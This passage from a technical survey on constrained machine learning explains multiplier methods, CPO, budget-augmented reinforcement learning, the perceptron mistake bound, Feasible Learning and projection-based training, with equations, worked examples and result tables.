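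The policy and the multiplier can use different measures of the quantity being limited. Tessler and colleagues want to limit average torque over an episode, but that average lacks the step-by-step structure that temporal-difference learning needs. They therefore train the policy on a discounted sum of torque, which has that structure, and update the multiplier with the average. This works if reducing the discounted sum also leads to policies that meet the limit on the average.

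They prove that training converges, with probability 1, to a policy that meets the limit. The proof assumes suitably shrinking step sizes and, more importantly, that every local minimum of the discounted cost is a policy within the real limit. The guarantee would fail if training could get stuck at a policy that exceeds the limit when no small change lowers its discounted cost. The assumption is plausible for torque, since a robot can always use less, down to none. The theorem does not guarantee that the final policy earns the most reward possible, and it allows violations during training.

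In the main experiments, six simulated robots had to move forward while keeping average torque below 25% of the maximum. Tessler and colleagues compared the adapting multiplier with four fixed weights. The table below covers three of the robots, and each cell gives the final torque and reward.

| Weight on torque | Swimmer | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4%, 94 | 37.8%, 2,990 | 24.6%, 3,364 |
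| 0.00001 | 37.4%, 65 | 40.8%, 2,462 | 28.4%, 3,199 |
| 0.1 | 32.8%, 17 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.6%, 824 |
| 100 | 2.4%, 12 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 17.8%, 266 |
| adapting | 24.0%, 73 | 26.7%, 1,547 | 25.2%, 592 |

A weight of 0.1 was too small for the swimmer and so large for the half-cheetah that the robot stopped earning reward. The adapting weight came close to the limit on both and kept much more of the reward than the fixed weights that met the limit. Across all six robots, it finished within the limit on three and slightly above it on the other three. It did badly on the walker, where an agent with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward. No fixed weight between 0.00001 and 0.1 was tested, and a designer who searched that 10,000-fold range might have found better ones. The experiments show that one fixed weight does not transfer between robots, but not that an adapting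 weight beats a well-tuned fixed one.

Tessler and colleagues also point out that an agent can earn more reward as it trains, so a penalty that suits a skilled agent may be too large for one that has just started. An adapting weight can start at zero, as it did for these robots, and grow as the agent improves. Safe RLHF, a later method, uses the same kind of update to train language models.

### Steps that should stay within the limit

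A multiplier reacts to violations that have already happened. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, aims to keep every new policy within the limit by estimating the effect of each update before making it.

The forecast uses the cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$, which is how much more cost an action leads to in a state than the current policy would incur there on average. From the current policy $\pi_k$, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest predicted gain in reward, subject to

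$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

The average is over states that the current policy visits and actions that the new one would choose. The second condition limits how far the action probabilities may move in one update, as measured by the KL divergence. The policies within this limit form the trust region, which is needed because the forecasts are accurate only near the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses the same kind of step, explains that the forecasts exactly match the true totals and their slopes at the current policy.

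Suppose the limit is 25. If the current policy has a cost of 22, the next step may raise the predicted cost by at most 3. If the current policy has a cost of 30, the next step must lower the predicted cost by at least 5. When no step inside the trust region can do that, the algorithm ignores reward for one update and moves in the direction that reduces cost.

CPO still computes a multiplier, which is the weight on the cost gradient that the solution subtracts from the reward gradient. But it recomputes this weight at every update from the current distance to the limit and keeps no record of earlier violations.

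Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far a new policy can exceed the limit:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the excess could be as high as 140, so under a limit of 25 the guarantee only rules out costs above about 165. Halving the possible excess would require dividing $\delta$ by four, which slows learning. A stricter update would never break the limit if it started from a feasible policy, but Achiam and colleagues expected its steps to be too small in practice.

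The bound also assumes that the algorithm solves each step exactly with accurate estimates. In practice, it uses linear approximations of reward and cost, then shortens the step until estimates from sampled data satisfy the conditions. The extra cost for approaching unsafe states, described earlier, adds a safety margin.

In practice CPO did much better than its worst-case bound. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated agents to run in a circle wider than the safe area, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought costs close to the limit in every task and mostly held them there. A primal-dual method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end, but often overshot or overcorrected before then. In one task, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, around update 350, when its costs shot up faster than the multiplier could adjust.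 Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the reward. Fixed penalties were also hard to set. For the four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to huge costs, and a weight of 5 kept it from ever learning to earn reward.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

CPO depends on estimates of future cost. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* that such methods enforce limits poorly when those estimates are wrong. But the agent can simply count the cost so far, as in the damage example at the start of the report.

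Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the unspent part of the allowance to the state. It starts at the limit and changes after every step:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

The discount factor for costs, $\gamma_c$, was 1 in their experiments, which makes this plain subtraction. With a budget of 25 and costs of 10, 8 and 9, the agent has 15 left, then 7, then −2. Costs are never negative, so an overspent budget can't recover. The agent receives its normal reward as long as $z_t \ge 0$. Once $z_t$ drops below 0, it receives a penalty of fixed size $n$ at each step instead.

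This brings back a fixed penalty, but the agent now knows how close it is to incurring it. The policy can take a risky shortcut with 20 units left and avoid the same shortcut with 2 left. A policy trained with an ordinary multiplier has no access to this information and treats both situations alike. (A related method puts the multiplier itself into the state.)

If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite expected loss would stay within the budget with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under this penalty is also the best among all policies that stay within the budget with probability 1. Because computers need a finite penalty $n$, they also prove that the standard equations of reinforcement learning still hold for finite $n$, and that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows. The proofs assume bounded losses,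 a closed and bounded set of actions, and transitions that vary continuously. At least one policy must also be able to stay within the budget with certainty, because otherwise every policy would have an infinite expected loss under the infinite penalty.

The tests used five trained policies per algorithm, each run for 100 episodes. When swinging up a simulated pendulum, the versions with a budget in the state stayed within it in every test episode, while CPO and the multiplier methods sometimes exceeded it. On a double pendulum, CPO and the multiplier method met the limit on average by concentrating on the task from some starting positions and on safety from others, so an average limit can be misleading even when nothing in the environment is random. In a harder navigation task, the budget method also broke the limit in a few episodes, and it did worse on the task on average because it gave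 up reward for safety in some episodes.

When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget from the double pendulum's policy, the policy became too cautious, left much of the budget unused and performed worse. Raising the penalty $n$ to 100 reduced violations, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 led to more of them, probably because of numerical problems. This fits the previous section's warnings about very large penalties.

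The limit can change after training, which is one practical advantage. Sootla and colleagues found that policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few violations. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 removed most of these violations. But the method does nothing to prevent violations during training, and they did not study several limits at once.

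Jiang and colleagues work out how large a finite penalty has to be when the state includes the accumulated cost. In their version, an episode whose total cost $D$ exceeds the limit loses $\lambda D$ in reward. Suppose the best possible policy earns 100 when it ignores the limit, and the best policy that never exceeds it earns 60. The optimal policy under the penalty must be worth at least 60, because the safe policy is still available. Its average loss from penalties therefore can't be more than 40. Every violating episode loses at least $\lambda d$, so

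$$\Pr[\,D > d\,] \le \frac{40}{\lambda d}$$

With a limit of 10, a weight of 80 keeps the probability of a violation at or below 5%. A similar argument gives a large enough weight for a limit on expected cost. These weights ensure that the policy is feasible but may make it more cautious than necessary. In their practical algorithm, Jiang and colleagues start with a high weight and reduce it by 5% whenever recent episodes have all stayed within the limit, down to a set minimum.

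### A running total for tasks that never end

Some systems, such as a wireless transmitter, run continuously and have no episodes after which a budget could reset. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, adapt the idea to a limit on the long-run average. They put the running total $z_t$ of signed violations into the state, and change the reward to

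$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1})$$

The function $\Phi$ is zero when the total $z$ is negative, grows in proportion to $z^2$ up to some value $W$, and is linear above it. Suppose $W = 100$ and the final slope is 20. A violation that takes the total from 5 to 6 then adds 1.1 to the agent's penalty, while one that takes it from 50 to 51 adds 10.1. Above 100, each unit adds 20.

The slope of $\Phi$ therefore acts like a multiplier that grows with past violations, up to a maximum. But unlike a multiplier, the running total can go below zero, so an agent that has stayed below the limit for a long time can later exceed it for a while without penalty. This is acceptable if only the average matters.

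When the total falls from 6 to 5, the agent gets its 1.1 back. Over a whole run these changes cancel, so the modified reward adds up to the original reward minus $\Phi$ of the final total. Yu and colleagues use this to show that, with high probability, both the accumulated violation and the reward lost compared with the best policy grow at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Making a run four times as long roughly doubles the bound on total violation and roughly halves the bound on average violation per step. Earlier methods that were fast enough to run had bounds of order $T^{2/3}$ or worse in this setting.

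They attribute the improvement to including the total in the state, which makes the modified reward a fixed function. When a multiplier changes instead, it alters the reward that the algorithm plans with and therefore all of its value estimates, which adds error to the analysis. The agent also doesn't need to learn how the total changes, because that is simple addition.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions: states and actions are finite, the reward and cost functions are known in advance, and some policy meets the limit by a known margin. The algorithm also requires as input how much certain long-run values vary between states, and the best policy must have the same average reward and cost from every starting state. In a small simulated test of 32,000 steps, the algorithm violated the limit less and lost less reward than the most similar multiplier method. Another method earned more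 reward than the best feasible policy, but only because it kept violating the limit, with total violation growing in proportion to time.

### Violations first, reward second

An agent can also avoid weighing violations against reward altogether. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) describes an agent that learns two values for each action. $Q_R$ is the expected future reward, and $Q_V$ is the negative of the expected number of future violations. The agent first keeps only the actions with the highest $Q_V$, then chooses the one with the highest $Q_R$ among them. Alcaraz took this design from an earlier agent by Neufeld, whose work on restraining bolts appeared in the previous section.

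In one example, a taxi has to pick up a passenger. The speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour, and the taxi is not allowed to stop on the road because there is a parking space nearby.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent discards stopping and speeding, then drives at 50. A fixed penalty above 40 would lead to the same choice here, but not if stopping earned 1,000. With strict priority, the size of the reward makes no difference. Keeping two values also allows a separate discount factor for violations. Alcaraz recommends setting it to 1 for tasks that end, so that a distant violation counts in full. This avoids the problem from the previous section, where a delayed failure required a very large penalty.

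Whether an action counts as a violation depends on the situation. Alcaraz models several stakeholders, such as the taxi company and the police, each with arguments for and against applying a rule. In the model, the company might argue that taxis may stop on the road, and the police might reply that this exception doesn't hold near a parking space. A program works out which arguments survive and reports a violation if the agent broke a rule that still applies.

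As in the previous section, strict priority makes the agent give up reward for even a small reduction in violations, and that reduction may only be an error in its estimates. Alcaraz therefore tests a version with a tolerance. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, with rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict agent takes the first, while an agent with a tolerance of 0.3 takes the second. Unlike a limit in a CMDP, this tolerance applies again at every decision, so small concessions can add up over an episode.

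Alcaraz tested the agents in small grid worlds with 2 million training steps. In the first, the strict agent learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of the 79 possible without breaking any rules. In another, the tolerant agent cut across a pavement, accepting one violation for a higher reward. Alcaraz gives no formal guarantees and leaves tests with deep neural networks to future work.

Much still depends on how people define a violation. In a version of the game without a penalty for waiting, the agent learned to wait until evening to pick up its passenger, because an exception to the speed limit applied then. It earned the highest possible reward and committed no violations.

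## The case for limits instead of a loss or reward

In the methods described so far, limits restrict an agent that is pursuing another objective, usually reward. Some researchers drop that objective and make meeting the limits the whole task, an idea older than most of machine learning. This can work if people can state what counts as good enough, and a learner that meets the limits then has nothing left to improve.

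### Machines that rest when nothing is wrong

In the 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine called the homeostat from four connected electrical units. Each unit had a pivoting magnet that Ashby wanted to stay near its central position. When a magnet swung too far, its unit changed its own settings at random. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *HOMEOSTAT*, the machine came to rest only once it found behaviour that kept the critical variable within the desired limits.

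Ashby was trying to explain how living things adapt. An animal survives only while its essential variables, such as body temperature, stay within a viable range. Di Paolo (2006), in a lecture on Ashby's ideas, defines behaviour as adaptive if it helps to keep the essential variables within these limits. Behaviour can therefore be adaptive without bringing body temperature to an ideal value.

The homeostat treated a violation as a yes-or-no event. A broken limit triggered a change but didn't indicate which change would help, so the machine had to search at random. If one setting in 100 is stable, a random search takes 100 tries on average.

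The relaxation method, which Shmuel Agmon, Theodore Motzkin and Isaac Schoenberg introduced in two papers in 1954, also uses the size and direction of a violation. It looks for a point $x$ that satisfies a list of linear inequalities $a_i \cdot x \le b_i$. When the current point breaks one of them, the method moves it straight towards the boundary:

$$x \leftarrow x - \beta\,\frac{a_i\cdot x - b_i}{\|a_i\|^2}\,a_i$$

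The numerator is the violation, so a point that is twice as far over the limit moves twice as far. With $\beta = 1$, the step is a projection, which moves the point to the nearest one that meets this limit. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) allows any $\beta$ between 0 and 2, and values above 1 carry the point past the boundary. Some versions take the inequalities in turn. *A Sampling Kaczmarz-Motzkin Algorithm for Linear Feasibility* (2016) describes a version that instead corrects the most violated inequality at each step and stops when none is violated.

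Suppose the limits are $3x_1 + 4x_2 \le 10$ and $x_2 \ge 0$, and the search starts at $(6, 3)$, where $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 30$. With $\beta = 1$, the first step leads to $(3.6, -0.2)$, which meets the first limit exactly but breaks the second. Correcting the second gives $(3.6, 0)$, which breaks the first by 0.8. That violation shrinks to 0.51 after another round and 0.33 after the next, but never reaches zero. With $\beta = 1.5$, the search moves to $(2.4, -1.8)$, then $(2.4, 0.9)$, then about $(2.26, 0.71)$, where it stops because both limits are met.

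If a solution exists, the method converges to one, but it may only get there in the limit, as in the first of these runs. *On Chubanov's method for Linear Programming* (2012) notes that people therefore stop once the remaining violations are very small. *Survey of a Class of Iterative Row-Action Methods* (2024) adds that different starting points can lead to different solutions, as in the tolerance example at the start of the report. A variant called Hildreth's algorithm removes this ambiguity by finding the solution closest to the starting point.

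### The perceptron and its mistake bound

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, is a close relative of the relaxation method. It sorts examples into two classes. Each example is a list of numbers $x$ with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and the perceptron predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is its list of weights. The limit is that $y(w\cdot x)$ must be positive for every example. When an example breaks this limit, the perceptron makes the update

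$$w \leftarrow w + y\,x$$

and otherwise it changes nothing. The update raises $y(w \cdot x)$ for that example by $\|x\|^2$, which may or may not be enough to correct the mistake.

In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved a bound on the total number of mistakes a perceptron makes, and *Margins, Kernels and Non-linear Smoothed Perceptrons* (2015) credits Block with the same result in the same year. Suppose no example has a length greater than $R$, and some unit vector $v$ separates the classes with margin $\rho$, so that $y(v\cdot x) \ge \rho$ for every example. A perceptron that starts from $w = 0$ then makes at most $(R/\rho)^2$ mistakes.

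The proof in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) tracks two quantities. One is $v\cdot w$, which measures how far the weights have moved in the right direction. Each mistake adds $y(v\cdot x)$ to it, which is at least $\rho$, so after $M$ mistakes

$$v\cdot w \ge M\rho$$

The other is the squared length of the weights. A mistake changes it by $2y(w\cdot x) + \|x\|^2$. The first term can't be positive, because the perceptron has just got this example wrong, and the second is at most $R^2$. After $M$ mistakes, therefore,

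$$\|w\|^2 \le MR^2$$

Since $v$ has length 1, $v \cdot w$ can't exceed the length of $w$. Putting the pieces together gives

$$M\rho \ \le\ v\cdot w\ \le\ \|w\|\ \le\ \sqrt{M}\,R$$

and dividing by $\sqrt{M}\,\rho$ and squaring gives $M \le (R/\rho)^2$. Progress in the right direction grows in proportion to the number of mistakes, while the length of $w$ grows at most with its square root, so the mistakes have to stop.

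With $R = 1$ and a margin of 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, even if it sees a million examples. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the bound doesn't depend on how many numbers describe each example either.

The perceptron's final weights are the sum of $y\,x$ over all its mistakes. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives an equivalent version of the algorithm that stores a counter for each training example and adds 1 whenever the perceptron gets that example wrong. An example's influence on later predictions therefore grows with the number of mistakes it has caused, and an example that has caused none has no influence.

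If no separating vector exists, a perceptron that cycles through the same examples never stops making mistakes. Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove that the number of mistakes is still at most $(R/\rho + \sqrt{S})^2$ for any vector $v$ and margin $\rho$. $S$ is the total amount by which $v$ falls short of the margin on the rounds where the perceptron erred, measured in units of the margin. With $R/\rho = 10$ and $S = 25$, the bound is 225. But each further pass through the data can add to $S$, so the bound no longer guarantees that the mistakes will stop.

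### One multiplier for each example

Feasible Learning, the method of Ramirez and colleagues from the start of the report, applies the same principle to neural networks. Since it has no objective beyond its limit of $\epsilon$ on each example's loss, its Lagrangian contains only the violations:

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(\ell_i(\theta)-\epsilon\big)$$

Each training example has its own multiplier $\lambda_i$, which starts at zero. Training alternates between two updates:

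$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta_\lambda(\ell_i(\theta)-\epsilon)\big)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

The second update is an ordinary gradient step, except that it weights each example by its multiplier. The multipliers have to change first, because the model's parameters can't change while all the multipliers are zero.

Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the multiplier step size is 0.1. The table shows the loss for each of three examples and its multiplier after the update.

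| Round | Hard example | Medium example | Easy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5, 0.20 | 0.7, 0.02 | 0.2, 0 |
| 2 | 1.5, 0.30 | 0.4, 0.01 | 0.2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.31 | 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0 |

By round 3 the hard example barely exceeds the limit, but it still has a large weight because it was difficult to fit. The easy example has had no influence on the model. Its loss has risen a little, which is allowed.

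This makes the multipliers a useful record of which examples were hard to fit. When Ramirez and colleagues trained a network to guess people's ages from photographs, some images ended with a small loss and a large multiplier, including a blurred picture, a picture of an unusually old person, and one of a subject who appeared more than once with different ages. The network had memorised these images, so their final losses did not reveal the difficulty. The method only requires storing one extra number per example, which is negligible for a large model.

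The limit also has a concrete meaning. In classification, the usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A limit of 0.51 on this loss requires $p \ge 0.6$.

Ramirez and colleagues use the example of a recommendation service to argue for limits on individual examples. The company may care about average viewing time, but each user wants suitable recommendations, and excellent recommendations for other users don't make up for bad ones. Minimising the worst loss would also protect each user, but it would keep reducing that loss after it had become acceptable.

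### When no model can meet the limits

If the same photograph appears twice, once labelled 30 and once labelled 40, no model can predict both ages exactly. A limit of zero on the error therefore makes the problem infeasible, and the multipliers for these two examples grow without bound. The gradients from these examples eventually dominate training and can destabilise it.

Ramirez and colleagues therefore add a slack variable $u_i \ge 0$ to each limit, which is the amount by which training may relax it, and charge for its use:

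$$\min_{\theta,\,u\ge 0}\ \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i u_i^2 \quad \text{subject to}\quad \ell_i(\theta) \le \epsilon + u_i$$

They call this Resilient Feasible Learning. If a model can meet all the original limits, the best slack is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the best slack for a given multiplier comes from setting the slope of the Lagrangian, $\alpha u_i - \lambda_i$, to zero, which gives $u_i = \lambda_i/\alpha$. The multiplier update then becomes

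$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta_\lambda(\ell_i(\theta)-\epsilon-\lambda_i/\alpha)\big)$$

The new term makes old violations affect the multiplier less over time. If a loss stays 0.25 above its limit and $\alpha = 0.1$, the multiplier settles at 0.025 instead of growing by the same amount every round.

Slack also brings the method back towards ordinary training. Putting the settled value of each multiplier, $\alpha\max(0, \ell_i - \epsilon)$, into the formula leaves the problem

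$$\min_\theta\ \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i \max\big(0,\ \ell_i(\theta)-\epsilon\big)^2$$

This is a loss with a tolerance, summed over the examples, so it again allows a larger violation on one example in exchange for smaller ones on others. It has the same solutions as the version with multipliers, but with a limit of 0.51, minimising it directly gave 88% accuracy on a standard image task, compared with 92% for the multipliers. Ramirez and colleagues attribute the gap to the squaring, which makes gradients very large for large losses and very small for small ones.

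### Average and worst-case results

In their experiments, one network classified small images into ten categories (the CIFAR-10 data set), a similar one predicted ages from faces, and two language models learned which of two answers to a prompt people should prefer. The table gives losses on examples not used in training. The limit was zero for the image and age tasks, and their slack rows use $\alpha = 0.001$.

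| Task | Training method | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| images | average loss | 0.30 | 12.8 |
| images | limits | 0.33 | 16.1 |
| images | limits with slack | 0.31 | 7.2 |
| ages | average loss | 0.42 | 11.1 |
| ages | limits | 0.47 | 12.4 |
| ages | limits with slack | 0.38 | 11.4 |
| preferences, larger model | average loss | 0.40 | 3.4 |
| preferences, larger model | limits with slack | 0.42 | 2.7 |
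| preferences, smaller model | average loss | 0.40 | 7.4 |
| preferences, smaller model | limits with slack | 0.46 | 5.4 |

A method that limits every loss should do well on the worst case, though its average may be worse. The preference results fit this. In image classification, all three methods reached about 93% accuracy, but plain limits made the worst case worse, and only the version with slack improved it. That improvement depended on $\alpha$, since the worst loss was still 15.0 with $\alpha = 1$.

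One reason for the poor worst cases is that training did not meet the limits. In a run that required every training image to have a loss of at most 0.51, the worst loss was about 5, which corresponds to a probability below 1% for the correct answer. The experiment therefore tested an attempt at Feasible Learning more than Feasible Learning itself. Even a model that met every limit in training could exceed them on new examples.

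The age results are less stable. The data set included some people more than once with different labels, so a limit of zero was unattainable, and slack clearly helped in these runs. But in another set of runs in the same paper, plain limits beat average-loss training, at 0.41 to 0.45. Ramirez and colleagues don't claim that their method is better in general. Slack makes the choice of $\epsilon$ less critical, but the designer must also choose $\alpha$, which they say may take extensive tuning.

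### Using only the direction of a violation

Another group of methods changes the gradient step itself. An early example is *Violation-Guided Learning for Constrained Formulations in Neural-Network Time-Series Predictions* (Wah and Qian, 2001). Wah and Qian noted that an ordinary gradient search gets little guidance once stuck in a poor local minimum, and they used constraint violations to provide more. On standard benchmarks, their networks predicted ten to a hundred times better than earlier ones and used fewer weights.

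Van Baelen and Karsmakers (2022), in *Constraint Guided Gradient Descent*, take only a direction from each violation. While the network breaks a limit, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\Big(\nabla \mathcal{L} + 1.5\,d\,\max\big(\mu,\ \|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|\big)\Big)$$

Here $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of an ordinary loss, $d$ is a direction that points away from the permitted region, and $\mu$ is a small positive number. If the loss gradient has length 4 and pushes the wrong way, the limit adds an opposing push of length 6, so the model still moves toward the permitted region. With a fixed penalty, the two gradients can cancel, and training can stop at a model that still breaks the limit. The update doesn't depend on the size of the violation, so the limits don't need a slope.

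Suitable step sizes provably lead to the permitted region if $d$ follows the shortest path from it. For a real network nobody knows that path, so in practice $d$ is a simpler choice, such as "raise this output". In one test with 200 training examples, networks predicted the next day's lowest and highest temperatures, and one limit was that the lowest could not exceed the highest. Networks trained with the limits met 99.96% of them, compared with 75% for networks trained without them.

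Those networks still had a loss, which the same researchers removed in *Constraints as Alternative Learning Objective in Deep Learning* (2024). For classification, they required the probability of the correct class to be above a level $T$ and every other probability to be below a level $F$. For predicting numbers, they required each prediction to be within $\delta$ of the right answer.

Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 99.3% to between 99.0% and 99.1% on handwritten digits and staying at about 87.5% on CIFAR-10. The share of satisfied limits on new CIFAR-10 images rose from about 80% to 97%, which Van Baelen and Karsmakers take to mean that correct predictions were more confident. But the wrong predictions were probably confident too. A confident mistake breaks only two of the ten limits on an image, one for the correct class and one for the predicted class. If all the wrong predictions,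 12.5% of the total, were confident, they would break 2.5% of the limits, which is most of the 3% that were broken. The average loss also rose from 0.39 to 0.66 under the strictest limits, as it would if mistakes had become more confident.

Accuracy in predicting numbers depended on the tolerance. In a task about household spending, a tolerance of 0.005 gave a slightly lower mean squared error than the usual loss (0.0016 compared with 0.0018). With a tolerance of 0.1, the error more than doubled, to 0.0038. One would expect this from a learner that stops at the edge of the permitted range. It is a drawback if the designer chose a loose limit out of caution rather than because errors within it don't matter.

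### Every operation as a constraint

The methods above limit a network's outputs and still use gradients to change its weights. Veit Elser's *Learning without loss* (2021) also turns the network's internal arithmetic into constraints. The approach comes from phase retrieval, where scientists reconstruct an image from incomplete measurements by looking for an image that belongs to two sets. One set contains every image that fits the measurements, and the other contains every image with certain known properties.

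A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the results. In ordinary training, the inputs and weights determine the sum. Elser instead treats the inputs, weights and sum as separate unknowns that may disagree at first, and adds the constraint that they must agree. A projection then makes the smallest change that satisfies this constraint.

If a neuron with a single input has a weight of 0.5, an input of 0.5 and a recorded sum of 1.5, the numbers are inconsistent, because the weight times the input is 0.25. The nearest consistent values are all 1. The projection changes each number by 0.5, so it spreads the correction between the neuron's weight, the earlier neuron that supplied the input, and the later ones that use the sum.

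So that all these projections can run at once, the method gives each neuron and each training example its own copy of the numbers they share. A further constraint requires the copies to be equal, and projecting onto it replaces them with their average. The constraint at the output is that the network gives the right answer, possibly by some margin. Elser sorts all the constraints into two groups, $A$ and $B$, so that the projections within a group don't interfere. Training looks for a state $z$ of the whole network that satisfies both groups.

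The simplest procedure, alternating projections, goes back and forth between the groups. Another, called Douglas–Rachford, uses reflections, which continue past the nearest point by the same distance again:

$$z \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z + R_A(R_B(z))\big), \qquad R_A(z) = 2P_A(z) - z$$

$P_A$ is the projection onto group $A$, and $R_B$ is defined like $R_A$. The two procedures differ when the groups come close without meeting. If $A$ allows only the number 0 and $B$ only the number 1, alternating projections jumps between 0 and 1 forever. Douglas–Rachford moves one unit further at every step, and in a large problem this drift can carry it to a place where the groups meet. Elser's algorithm is a version of Douglas–Rachford with an adjustable step size.

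Compromised data is a problem for a method with hard constraints. Elser handles it by letting a set number of examples miss their limits completely, unlike slack, which lets every example miss by a little. In a test on handwritten digits, the algorithm could ignore 5 images in each batch of 1,000, and it ignored those whose outputs would have had to move furthest to meet their limits. Many of these images showed strikingly bad handwriting.

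Elser tested small networks on hard problems, where gradient training often gets stuck. One task was to learn a logical circuit with 13 true-or-false inputs from half of its 8,192 possible cases. The projection method reliably fitted all the training cases. In about 8% of its runs on the harder circuits, gradient training still got more than 1% of the training cases wrong.

### How projections compare with gradient training

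In *A Projection-Based Framework for Gradient-Free and Parallel Learning*, Bergmeister, Lal and colleagues (2026) built general software for this approach and tested it on more standard networks. The table compares Douglas–Rachford with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic gradient method, and Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each parameter. Each cell gives accuracy on new data and training time in seconds.

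| Task and network | SGD | Adam | Projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits, 1 hidden layer | 96.8%, 171 | 98.1%, 5 | 95.8%, 4 |
| digits, 4 hidden layers | 96.9%, 96 | 98.1%, 6 | 85.5%, 11 |
| particle physics, 1 hidden layer | 66.9%, 56 | 74.6%, 27 | 67.1%, 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers with shortcuts | 54.1%, 1,005 | 59.4%, 124 | 31.4%, 365 |
| next letter in Shakespeare, 1 hidden layer | 35.7%, 481 | 49.9%, 20 | 32.4%, 849 |

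Projections came close to SGD's accuracy in the shallow networks for digits and particle physics, in far less time. Adam was the most accurate throughout, and the gap was wide for photographs and text. The times measure how long each method took to get within 1% of its own best validation accuracy, so a method that levels off early at a low accuracy looks fast.

Comparisons per step are even harder to interpret. A projection step on the digits took about a tenth as long as a gradient step, but the projection method performed 50 steps on each batch of data, while the gradient methods moved to a new batch after each step. Bergmeister and colleagues note this and suggest that reusing the data explains much of the speed.

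Depth is a problem because a projection changes only neighbouring parts of the network, so corrections take many steps to travel from the output to the first layer. With four hidden layers, accuracy on digits fell to 85.5%. Connecting every hidden layer directly to the output raised it to 94.9%. Memory is the other main obstacle because the method stores a copy of each shared weight for every place and every example that uses it. A network with four convolutional layers could therefore have only 16 units per layer on a processor with 96 gigabytes of memory.

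The approach has advantages that don't show up in accuracy results. It can correct half of the network's operations at once, then the other half, whereas gradient training has to work through the layers in order. Projections also work for operations without a useful slope, such as rounding to a few permitted values. But the mathematical guarantees cover only convex sets (those that contain the line segment between any two of their points), and a neuron's constraint isn't convex.

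Bergmeister and colleagues' method uses no gradients through the network, but it still takes its target from a loss. They tried a constraint that required the correct output to exceed a margin, but the margin needed careful tuning. In their experiments they instead used a step at the output that lowers the ordinary classification loss without moving the outputs too far.

### A robot with no reward

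Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning. Designers of robot controllers usually add up several rewards and penalties, and spend a lot of time adjusting their weights. Ishihara and colleagues set the reward to zero and describe the task entirely through limits. With the reward gone, the agent maximises

$$\sum_m \lambda_m\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t g_m(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

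where $g_m$ is the room left under limit $m$, and is negative when the robot breaks it. This looks exactly like a weighted sum of rewards, but the weights are multipliers, so training adjusts them.

They tested it on Tachyon 3, a Sony robot with six telescopic legs and a wheel on each. The robot had to stand up from a random starting pose without damaging itself.

| Quantity | Limit | When it applies |
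|---|---|---|
| hip angles and leg extensions | within 0.001 radians or metres of the target | at the end |
| falling over | never | at the end |
| body touching the floor | never | throughout |
| speed of the hip joints | at most 2 radians per second | throughout |
| tilt of the body | at most about 0.6 degrees | at the end |

Earlier work on a four-legged robot penalised its pose at every moment while it was getting up. Ishihara and colleagues limit only the final pose, because it doesn't matter what the robot looks like on the way. This is a good argument for limits, because a designer who adds a penalty at every step is penalising poses they don't really care about, only to make learning easier.

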